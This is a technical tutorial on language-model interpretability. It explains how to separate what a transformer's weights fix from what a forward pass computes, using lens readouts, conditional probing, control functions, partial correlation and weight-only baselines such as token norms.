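# Telling apart what a language model's weights already encode and what it computes on a given text

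## What the weights fix and what a forward pass adds

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Interpretability researchers study how the network arrives at those probabilities, mostly by measuring the vectors it produces along the way. Training fixes the network's parameters, called weights, and these alone can determine much of what a researcher measures. Quite a few measurements can therefore be predicted, at least in part, without running the network on the text. Such a measurement may be accurate and still be weak evidence about what the model did with a particular text.

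Suppose someone stops GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, early in its processing of "She left the keys on" and translates the vector at the last word into a ranked list of vocabulary items. The word "the", a sensible continuation, ranks near the top. But "the" is the most common word in English, and the same procedure may well rank it near the top after almost any text, including texts where it makes no sense. Its high rank here therefore doesn't show that the model has already worked out the grammar.

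The effect can be large. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, checked how high an early readout ranked GPT-2's eventual top word on each of 60 prompts. At layer 0 the median rank was 43, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Subtracting a fixed number for each word, the same for every prompt, worsened the median rank to 910. Those numbers correlate at 0.656 with the logarithm of word frequency. This is a small test by a self-described beginner, and the post does not state whether "layer 0" means before or after the first block of the network. Rank 910 is also still within the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the fixed numbers don't fully explain the early ranking. In a clearer case from the same post, one altered readout beat its rival at 7 of 11 layers, even though it ranked only nine different words first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas.

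### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A fixed program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks. In the text "The dog bit the man.", the last token is the full stop. The model looks up the full stop's vector in the embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The numbers in that vector are fixed, so they are the same in every text. Some models, including GPT-2, add a second vector that marks the token's position.

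The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the input embedding and everything that attention and MLP blocks have added so far. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the bottom of the network. By the top, it holds the prediction of the next token.

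Each layer adds to the full stop's residual stream twice, first through attention. An attention head multiplies the full stop's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including the full stop by a matrix W_K to get keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to one. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, averages the results using the attention pattern as weights, and adds the average to the full stop's residual stream. Attention is the only step in the network that moves information from one token position to another.

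The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and processes each position separately. One matrix maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and the second as a set of stored vectors, each of which the model adds in proportion to how strongly its detector fired.

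After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream vector. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. Many newer models don't subtract the mean. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the normalized residual stream is the token's score, or logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

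| Part | What training fixes | What exists only during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | W_E, one vector per token | which vectors the text selects |
| Attention head | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | queries, keys, values, the attention pattern |
| MLP | both matrices and any biases | neuron activations |
| Normalization | learned multipliers γ and offsets β | the mean μ and the scale s |
| Unembedding | W_U, one vector per token | the logits |

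The puzzle about "the" now has an exact form. Write h for the final residual stream and u_w for the unembedding vector of token w. With GPT-2's kind of normalization,

logit(w) = u_w · γ(h − μ)/s + u_w · β

The first term can only be computed on a text, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that the second is independent of the input. The GPT-2 test subtracted this second term, which is one number per token that anyone with the weights can compute.

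### Same words, different order

"The man bit the dog." has the same six tokens as the first sentence, with the full stop in the same place, so comparing the two lets us separate three things.

A static signal is a quantity computed from the model's parameters alone, so it is the same for every text. One example is u_w · β, which favours the same tokens after the dog sentence, the man sentence and a page of computer code.

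A context-free signal depends on which tokens are present but not on how they interact. The sum of the six embeddings is context-free, so it is identical for the two sentences, though it would change if "cat" replaced "dog". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) encounter the same property in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* when they look for a vector that represents a whole phrase, since adding or averaging token vectors gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black".

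Contextual computation is what a forward pass, a single run of the network over a text, adds by processing the tokens together. "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." contain the same tokens, so everything static and everything context-free is equal by the full stop. If the model's predictions differ there, contextual computation must be responsible. The predictions have to be compared at the full stop because the model has processed different words by "bit", "The dog" in one case and "The man" in the other, and a difference there could come from the words alone.

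*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measures the contrast in T5, a language model from Google. The experimenters shuffled texts in blocks of eight words, then four, two and one, and compared the average vector of each shuffled text with that of the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The similarity for T5's contextual vectors fell from 0.906 with blocks of eight to 0.729 with full shuffling, while the similarity for its token embeddings stayed near 0.90 throughout. Averages over exactly the same tokens should have a similarity of 1, so something other than order must have lowered the embedding score, but the important result is that the score stayed nearly constant as the blocks got smaller. GPT-2's averaged vectors moved less than T5's under the same measure. That need not mean GPT-2 computes less from order, since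 averaging over positions can hide a difference that is plain at any one of them.

Sensitivity to word order is a convenient sign that tokens interact, but they can also interact in a model that ignores order. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) recounts a 2020 analysis by Wang and colleagues, according to which BERT, an older Google model, is essentially a bag-of-words representation without its position encodings. Shuffling the input to such a model would change nothing of substance, but its attention heads could still let "river" alter the vector for "bank", which is contextual computation by the definition above. A measurement that stays the same after shuffling may therefore have a context-free explanation, but the shuffling test alone can't confirm it.

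The three categories don't match the rows of the table either. A first-layer neuron may respond only to the identity of the current token, so its activation exists only during a run but doesn't depend on context. The normalization scale s depends on the entire final vector, so even the part of a logit that comes directly from the token's embedding grows or shrinks somewhat with the context.

### The zero-layer transformer, and one layer more

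The cleanest case is a transformer with all its layers removed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start from this zero-layer model, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Leaving out normalization and biases, as they do, its predictions are

logits = W_U W_E t

where t is a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The product W_U W_E is the simplest example of a virtual weight, a direct linear connection between two components that one obtains by multiplying the matrices between them. Here it is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Everything the model can ever predict stands in that table before any text arrives, and a text merely picks the column. (In strict terms the table is static and the prediction drawn from it is context-free.) Since nothing can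 pass between positions, the best such a table can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. After a full stop the zero-layer model makes one and the same prediction, whoever bit whom.

Full-sized models contain this table too. Every transformer's algebra includes a W_U W_E term, the "direct path" from embedding to unembedding that bypasses all the layers. In a large model, this term no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly, because other components predict part of them. Elhage and colleagues find that it tends to cover what general grammatical rules leave out, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also derives that the leading term of the output matrix is a bigram mapping at the start of training.

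Now add one attention layer and no MLP. The logits at position i become

logits = W_U W_E t_i + Σ a_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i, and a_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j. The bracket is another fixed table. For each token a head might attend to, it gives the amount by which that token would raise or lower every possible next token. A further fixed table, built from W_E, W_Q and W_K, scores how strongly each token would attend to each other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries per head. Elhage and colleagues searched them for large values and read off what they call skip-trigrams: given "keep" somewhere earlier and "in" as the current token, for example, a head raises "mind".

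Only a_ij is left for the run to supply. A thought experiment in the same paper shows this. The model is run once to record its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. On the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so anything the text contributed beyond the list of its tokens is in the patterns. The patterns depend on the tokens jointly because the softmax normalizes their scores together, so "man" gets less attention if something else in the text scores higher.

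One layer gives the model little context for the two sentences about the dog. If the heads had no information about position, the full stop would attend to "dog" and "man" by the same amounts in both sentences, and the logits would be identical. Elhage and colleagues' models feed position into the queries and keys, so a head can favour the token just before the full stop, which is "man" in one sentence and "dog" in the other. The predictions can then differ. But the full stop has still received only "man, one place back" and "dog, four places back", and nothing about which of them did the biting. The model needs heads that use the output of earlier heads to get that information. In a second layer, the queries and keys come from vectors that the first layer has already altered, so a table over pairs of tokens no longer determines the attention pattern. MLPs further weaken the link between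 such tables and what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models and call the omission a major weakness.

### Predictable signals that the model uses

Weights have no effect until a forward pass multiplies them by a vector, and contextual computation consists of the same multiplications, so what the weights encode can't be dismissed as an artefact separate from real computation. The skip-trigram tables show that reading the weights alone can correctly predict behavior. A head stores its three-token patterns in two separate two-token tables, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Anyone with the weights can predict these mistakes, and the head does push the model toward them.

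The same applies to the GPT-2 result. The model's output step adds the numbers that the author subtracted from the early readout, so those numbers helped determine each target word. Removing them from the readout but not from the target was bound to make the two match less well. The drop from 43 to 910 is good evidence that the readout owed much of its success to a static signal, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 makes no use of that signal.

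Context-free information can also be very useful. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could extract the answer to a problem from a finished chain of reasoning with its words scrambled. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was between 62% and 90%, but it was only between 0 and 2.7% when random words of similar overall frequency replaced the originals. Extraction is a relatively easy task, since the answer may be one of the words in the chain, and the models still ran full forward passes over the scrambled text. Even so, the result shows that which words are present can provide most of the information a task needs.

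A readout may also reflect the particular text and still have no bearing on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that when using the logit lens, a common readout, later layers can erase a word that led the list halfway through the network, and that what the model does rely on may never reach the top of the list. A static explanation is a hypothesis about whether the weights predict a measurement. Testing it doesn't show whether the model uses the thing measured, which needs a separate test.

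### Four kinds of measurement

Most of the claims at issue rest on one of four kinds of method, and each mixes something fixed with something from the run.

A lens translates an intermediate vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding directly to that vector. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues does the same after multiplying the vector by a matrix averaged over a thousand prompts. In the notation of Gong and colleagues, the Jacobian lens ranks tokens by the dot product of the vector from the run with a direction fixed for each token. The ranking therefore reflects the readout matrix as well as the hidden state, which *Sparse Readout Prism* observes is true of lenses generally.

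A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from the network's internal vectors. A high score shows that the property can be recovered from those vectors, but it may only reflect what the input already reveals, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*.

Attribution scores an input token or internal component by how much it contributed to an output. One standard version multiplies the gradient of the output by the token's embedding, so one of the two factors is a vector taken directly from W_E.

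A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary is the same for every text, and the forward pass determines only which features are active and how strongly. A feature's label therefore needs checking against a baseline, such as a token's frequency, a fixed word vector or a network with random weights.

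## Choosing a baseline and measuring what the running model adds

Suppose a probe reads the vector at "bark" in "The dogs bark" and correctly labels the word a verb. A researcher who reports this could be claiming that the information is present, meaning that someone can recover the part of speech from the vector. The researcher could also be claiming that the model computed the answer from context, using "dogs" to settle whether "bark" was a noun or a verb here. Or the claim could be that the model uses the information, so that its prediction of the next word would change if the vector indicated a noun. These claims need different evidence, and choosing a baseline is much easier after writing down which claim is being made.

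The weakest claim is that information is present in the model's vectors, because the probe only has to beat a guesser who always picks the most common label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a probe's success may reveal little about the model. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They almost certainly contain no less either, because two different sentences are very unlikely to produce identical vectors. In that sense, any information a probe could find was already in the sentence before the model ran.

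To support a claim that a model computes something from context, a researcher needs a baseline that includes the words but leaves out their interaction. A claim that the model uses the resulting information needs a separate experiment on the model, because probing measures only whether information is available, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts an internal state as a representation only if the network itself, and not just an outside probe, can exploit the information.

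Garg recommends deciding three things before looking at any probe score: the target, the restricted information the baseline gets, and the full information the model gets. For the word "bark", the target could be its part of speech, with the baseline given only the word and the model given the word and everything before it.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
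| Weight-only score | the parameters, or products of them | the forward pass | the measurement reflects this text, beyond a fixed preference |
| Model's input embedding, last token | one fixed vector from W_E | all other tokens and all layers | the model adds something to that token's identity |
| Model's input embeddings, averaged over tokens | which tokens are present | their order and interaction | the model adds something to the list of tokens |
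| Outside static embeddings, such as GloVe | word associations from another body of text | the model, word order and interaction | the result needs more than fixed word associations |
| Trained embeddings, randomized layers | W_E and the architecture | what training put into the layers | the trained layers matter |
| Fully randomized network | the architecture, and a distinct vector for each token | everything learned | training matters at all |

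The two rows on input embeddings can give quite different results. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) probed models for facts about named people and places. Pythia-2.8B's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into several tokens, so the last token is usually only a fragment of the name. For historical figures' year of death, the last token's embedding gave an R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for) of 0.34, and the average over the whole name gave 0.52. Anyone who compared a deep layer with the last token's embedding alone would have credited contextual computation with the gain from 0.34 to 0.52, which averaging the embeddings already provides.

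The randomized networks in the last two rows still use context. An attention head with random weights moves information between positions, and random embeddings give different tokens different vectors. A result that beats such a network is evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show how much of the result depends on context.

Some comparisons fall between these rows. *Where meaning lives* (2026) runs each word through the model on its own and compares the result with that for the same word in a fixed question, or averaged over 50 sentences from a web corpus. The isolated word still passes through every trained layer, so only the surrounding text is missing. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) removes the word and keeps the context. It predicts the vector at a word from the vector at the word before, to see how much of an effect the context would produce alone. In a model that reads from left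 to right, the earlier vector can't contain the coming word, though it may well contain a good guess at it. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) tests both removals, separately and together, by training new probes with the word hidden, with the context removed, and with both gone. It then averages the loss from hiding the word over the different states of the context.

### Beating a baseline and adding to it

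The usual way to use a baseline is to train one probe on it and another on the model's activations, then subtract the scores. This can be badly misleading, because the difference can be negative even when the activations encode information the baseline lacks. Suppose 90 of 100 words can only be one part of speech and the other 10 are ambiguous. A probe given only the identity of each word gets the 90 right and perhaps half of the others, for a score of 95. Now suppose the activations encode the correct part of speech for the 10 ambiguous words and nothing for the rest. A probe on these activations gets the 10 right and has to guess the other 90, so it might score 37.

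These activations contain exactly the information that the word's identity can't supply. A probe given both could score 100, which is 5 points above the baseline and the largest gain possible. Subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe given only the activations yields −58, which doesn't show this gain.

The comparison can also err in the opposite direction, because a layer might beat a baseline just by storing the same word-level facts in a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Beating the baseline is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a layer to have added something from context.

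### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a direct measure of what activations add to a baseline. The method trains one probe to predict a property from the baseline vector B joined end to end with a block of zeros, written [B; 0], and another to predict it from B joined to the activations A, written [B; A]. The measure is the second probe's score minus the first's. The zeros are only a placeholder, and any constant would do. Because both probes receive B, the measure doesn't depend on whether the activations also contain the information in B.

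The scores measure usable information, or V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message is as informative to such an observer as the decrypted one, and a sentence is as informative as BERT's vectors for it. Xu and colleagues instead limit the observer to a set V of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Decrypting a message then creates usable information, and a layer of a neural network can too.

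The basic quantity is the uncertainty left after seeing the activations:

H_V(Y | A) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any rule in V achieves from A

A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gives it 1/8 pays three. The usable information in A is the drop in this uncertainty compared with having no input, and the conditional version is the drop compared with having B:

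I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

The set V has to contain rules that ignore part of the input. A linear probe can do this by setting some weights to zero, but a network whose first layer randomly mixes A and B and stays frozen can't. When V meets this condition, the conditional quantity is never negative in theory, but estimates can fall below zero because researchers train the probes on limited data. Garg shows that when the property is a number instead of a label, dividing the measure by the property's variance gives the gain in R² from adding A to B.

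Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, with the model's own embedding layer as B and linear classifiers as V. Earlier work had suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. The entropies they report give these gains, in bits:

| RoBERTa layer | Layer alone minus embeddings alone | Layer with embeddings minus embeddings |
|---|---|---|
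| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The gain measured by subtraction falls by a fifth between layer 4 and layer 12, but the conditional gain falls by only 3%. The decline was mostly in information that the embeddings already supply, while what RoBERTa computed from context stayed accessible through layer 12. Conditioning had the same effect in ELMo, an older model with two contextual layers, where it reduced the gap between those layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For grammatical relations between words, conditioning reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers without removing them. For named entities and sentiment, it changed nothing, so the correction matters most for properties that a word's identity largely determines.

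A word may also keep influencing a vector after a linear probe has trouble identifying it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds signs of such a phase. A falling score for word identity therefore does not prove that the word has stopped influencing the vectors in later layers.

The baseline can be something other than a layer of the model. Garg ran conditional probes on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them. The baseline was a record of who had placed a disc on each square, ignoring all later flips. When each square was labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe scored 0.768 from the baseline and 0.767 from the baseline plus activations, so the activations added nothing. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player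 about to move, adding the activations raised the score from 0.808 to 0.989. If Garg had tried only the black and white labels, the linear probe would have missed nearly everything the model computes about flips. A conditional gain of zero means only that the activations did not help that kind of probe predict that target, and a different probe or target may still show a gain.

A small gain may also mean that the baseline left little room for improvement. In another experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the data became noisier, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain available to a linear predictor with the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model captured about 95% of the available improvement both times, so its smaller gain doesn't show that the representation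 got worse.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by stripping the context out of the activations. A control function c takes a contextual vector R and returns something poorer. Theirs identifies which word the vector belongs to and returns a fixed vector for that word. They define the gain for a property T as

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where H is ordinary entropy, with no limit on the observer. Since c(R) is computed from R, it can't contain anything about T that R lacks. It follows that G equals the information R has about T once c(R) is known, which is the conditional quantity again.

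They estimated G for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, using two kinds of fixed vector. One was fastText, a set of static embeddings trained on a separate body of text. The other, one-hot, gave each word only an identity, and the probe had to learn everything else about the word from its own training data. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. Some of their results, in bits, with gains also as a share of the property's total entropy:

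| Task | Entropy left by BERT | Entropy left by fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) |
| Grammatical relation, English | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) | 0.89 (19.9%) |
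| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) | 0.89 (22.4%) |

BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations, which depend more on the rest of the sentence, it did better in all eleven, but by less than 5% in five of them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is mostly a property of individual words and so a poor test of what a model does with context.

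The negative gain for Turkish is impossible in theory, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute such values to the difficulty of learning the control function from a finite training set. Hewitt and colleagues also object that in practice this method trains one probe on R and another on c(R), which amounts to the old subtraction. I_V was designed to address this problem. The probe on BERT's vectors has to recover the word-level facts from those vectors, while the probe on c(R) gets them directly. The gain of −0.13 shows that the Turkish facts were easier to extract from fastText, but not whether BERT would have added anything to fastText. A probe on both together could have tested that.

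The one-hot column shows how much the result depends on the choice of fixed vector. On the same Turkish words, BERT's vectors trail fastText's by 4.2% but lead one-hot vectors by 17.1%. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, which probably helps in Turkish, where word endings carry so much of the grammar.

The two groups also disagree about what a gain means. Pimentel and colleagues argue that with perfect probes, G would measure only how much the rest of a sentence helps to determine a word's label, which is a fact about the language and does not depend on BERT. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is therefore the wrong target. If the probe has limited power, the gain depends on how accessible the model has made the answer, which is closer to what most researchers want to know, but every result is then relative to V. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling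 for a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The conditional measure is still in use, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it in much the same way.

Control tasks test a probe on randomly assigned labels, which changes the target. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that this is equivalent to changing the representation, as long as the control is randomized.

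### Partial correlation

Often there is no probe at all, only a few columns of numbers. Each row might be a token in a text, with a readout score, an outcome such as the change in the model's output when someone deletes the token, and a static quantity that could explain both. Partial correlation gives the relation between readout x and outcome y that remains after removing what a straight-line dependence on z accounts for:

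r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In an invented example, z is the token norm, the length of the token's vector in W_E. The readout correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and with the norm at 0.70, and the outcome correlates with the norm at 0.75. If the norm were the only link between readout and outcome, they would still correlate at 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075. The denominator is √(0.51 × 0.4375), or about 0.47, so the partial correlation is about 0.16.

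In terms of R², the readout alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the outcome. The norm alone accounts for 56%, and adding the readout raises this to about 57%. A conditional probe with a single input would measure that gain of about one percentage point. The norm still correlates with the outcome at 0.58 after controlling for the readout, so the static quantity is clearly the better predictor here.

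The partial correlation of 0.16 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. With 100 independent tokens, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.35. If the outcome and the norm correlated at 0.65 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.27. The formula also removes only linear relations, so if the norm matters mainly above some threshold, part of its influence will look like a contribution from the readout. Comparing tokens with nearly equal norms is a useful check. Even a partial correlation of zero wouldn't show that the readout is wrong about the model, since the model may itself depend on the norm.

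### Common errors

A weak baseline makes almost any model look good. Garg suggests reporting several baselines, each containing the one before. For "bark" these might be the word alone, then the word and its predecessor, then all the earlier words in no particular order. Readers can then see which addition shrinks the model's advantage. Trying a more powerful predictor on the same baseline also helps. *Everyone Was Right* replaced its linear prediction from context with a small neural network. This cut the prediction error by 5–25%, but the share of the effect that context explained changed by at most 0.03 at any layer, which is good evidence that the linear version wasn't too weak.

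A baseline can also contain information that the model has to infer. Barenholtz used static vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, one for each Wikipedia article. Choosing a person's article already settles whom the name refers to, whereas a language model has to infer this from the tokens. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test items. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once someone supplies the right referent. They don't show that the model skipped identifying the referent. The vectors exist for only 63% of the historical figures, and those figures are easier for every method, so a fair comparison has to score all methods on the same figures.

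Unequal dimensions are another problem, since a probe with more inputs has more ways to fit the target. GloVe vectors have 300 entries, while the activations in Barenholtz's comparison have thousands. Barenholtz reduced the activations to the 300 directions along which they vary most, which lowered R² by at most 0.03, so the extra dimensions explained little of the models' lead. *No Training Required* (2019), an early study of random sentence encoders, also recommends using the same word embeddings, dimension, classifier and settings on both sides of a comparison. Scale matters too when joining two vectors, because many probes penalize large weights, and a block of small numbers needs larger weights to have the same effect. Barenholtz avoids this problem by dividing each block by its typical spread.

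Some researchers subtract the baseline from the activations instead of joining the two. They fit a linear map from the static vectors to the activations on training data, remove the predicted part, and train a probe on the rest. In ordinary least-squares regression, the R² of a probe on the remainder equals the gain that joining would have produced on the same data. Removing anything from a vector can hurt a probe, so Barenholtz runs two checks. One removes random directions that account for the same amount of variance. The other repeats the subtraction with the static vectors assigned to the wrong items. If either lowers the score as much as the real removal does, the drop wasn't due to the static content itself.

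Barenholtz found that appending static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly everything a linear probe could get from the static vectors. Measuring how much the activations add to the static vectors requires the opposite order, starting with the static vectors and appending the activations.

Other baselines include context even though they appear not to. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) predicted each token's vector at one layer from the same token's vector at the previous layer, without using other positions. The predicted change pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. But a vector taken from layer 10 already contains whatever ten layers of attention have gathered from the rest of the text. Predicting the next layer well from that vector may show that the update is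 regular, but it can't show that the result is independent of context.

Partial correlation has the same problem. Suppose z in the earlier example were the length of the token's vector at layer 10 instead of its length in W_E. If the model marks important tokens by lengthening their vectors, that length is part of the computation under study, and controlling for it removes the effect the researcher is looking for. The partial correlation could drop to zero even for an excellent readout.

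Controlling for a later quantity that two variables both help to cause can also create a correlation between them. If x and y are uncorrelated but each correlates at 0.60 with that quantity, their partial correlation is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. Keeping only the prompts that the model answered correctly can have a similar effect, since the answer is also a product of the run. Controlling for quantities fixed before the forward pass, such as a token's frequency, position or norm in W_E, doesn't carry this risk.

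## Weight-only quantities and how to compute them

Several baselines, such as a token's norm in W_E, require little more than a model's weight file. Each gives one number per token or pair of tokens, which a researcher can compare with a readout or attribution score from real runs. The arithmetic is simple, but the results can depend heavily on how the software loads the weights.

### Folding the final normalization into W_U

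Write x for the final vector after the normalization has rescaled it but before the learned multipliers γ and offsets β apply. With u_t as the unembedding vector of token t, the token's logit is

u_t · (γx + β) = (γu_t) · x + u_t · β

where γ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side moves the multipliers from the vector to the matrix. Researchers call this folding: they replace each u_t with v_t = γu_t and store u_t · β as a separate number for each token.

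Folding doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can greatly change the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that the final multipliers of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, reach about 82. If one coordinate is multiplied by 82 and another by 1, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (82, 1) and (82, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.9997.

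Gemma also stores its multipliers in an unusual form. The file contains w, and the code multiplies by 1 + w. Hollowell found values of w from about −1.10 to 81.50, so the actual multipliers range from about −0.10 to 82.50. Where w is 0, the model leaves the coordinate unchanged, but folding in w instead of 1 + w sets it to zero. A near-zero average of the stored values usually indicates this convention, but the values in Gemma's final normalization are too large for that check to work, so it is safer to read the architecture's code.

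TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, folds the multipliers in by default, so identical code can return different token vectors depending on a loading option. For a real final vector, v_t gives the model's own score, but the choice is less clear for a direction built by subtracting averages. Hollowell found that applying the multipliers to Gemma's emotion directions made their word lists much worse. A baseline should use the same form as the measurement being tested.

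### Why long token vectors rank high

Consider a readout that receives pure noise: a vector x whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Token t's score is the sum of v_ti · x_i over all coordinates i. Each term has variance v_ti², and the variances of independent terms add up, so

standard deviation of the score = √(Σ v_ti²) = ‖v_t‖

which is the token's norm. With hundreds of coordinates, the score usually follows a nearly normal distribution. A token of norm 1 has to land three standard deviations above average to exceed a score of 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. A token of norm 1.5 needs only two standard deviations and gets there 2.3% of the time, about 17 times as often.

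The advantage of long vectors grows toward the top of the list, where people look. A token whose vector has norm 1.5 is about 120 times as likely to score above 4 by chance as one with norm 1. If 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 have norm 1.5 and the rest have norm 1, on average about 3.8 of the long ones will score above 4 from noise alone, compared with 1.6 of the other 49,000. So 2% of the vocabulary takes most of the top places even when the text has no effect on the scores. Long vectors are just as common at the bottom of the list, so the norm predicts how extreme a token's scores are but not their average.

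Unit variance is a natural choice because normalization makes the mean square of x's entries almost exactly 1. But normalization fixes only this average over coordinates. In a real model, some coordinates may be large in nearly every text, and many vary together. If x has mean m and covariance matrix C over a set of texts, the token's score has mean v_t · m and variance v_tᵀCv_t. Estimating m and C takes forward passes, so the score's mean and variance are not weight-only quantities. They are still worth computing when a norm baseline fails, because a token whose vector points along m will rank high in most texts even if its norm is ordinary.

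The raw norm can also include a component that all token vectors share and that has no effect on the model's probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so subtracting the vocabulary's mean vector v̄ from every v_t changes no probability. The centered norm, ‖v_t − v̄‖, removes this shared component. Using the mean is a convention, because subtracting any other fixed vector would also leave the probabilities unchanged. The centered norm also depends on which tokens the mean includes, and the mean should exclude rows that never correspond to real text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* centers token vectors and then divides them by their length before matching them to attention heads. The division reduced the scores of tokens that were hard to interpret, and centering beforehand preserved the link to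 how likely the model is to generate each token.

The unembedding norm is a poor stand-in for word frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) measured the raw norms of four recent open models, and in Qwen3.8-27B the unembedding norm had a correlation of only 0.03 with frequency. A correlation near zero does not rule out a relationship that rises and then falls. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) found one early in the training of OLMo-1B, where unembedding norms grew with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and declined for the most common tokens. Ruling out both norm and frequency as explanations therefore requires controlling for each separately.

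### Cosine similarity between tokens

In the same noise calculation, the scores of tokens t and w have covariance v_t · v_w, so their correlation is the cosine similarity of v_t and v_w. If the cosine similarity is 0.6 and noise raises one token's score four standard deviations above its average, the other token's score will be about 2.4 standard deviations above its own average. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens of equal norm, that puts the other token at around rank 400.

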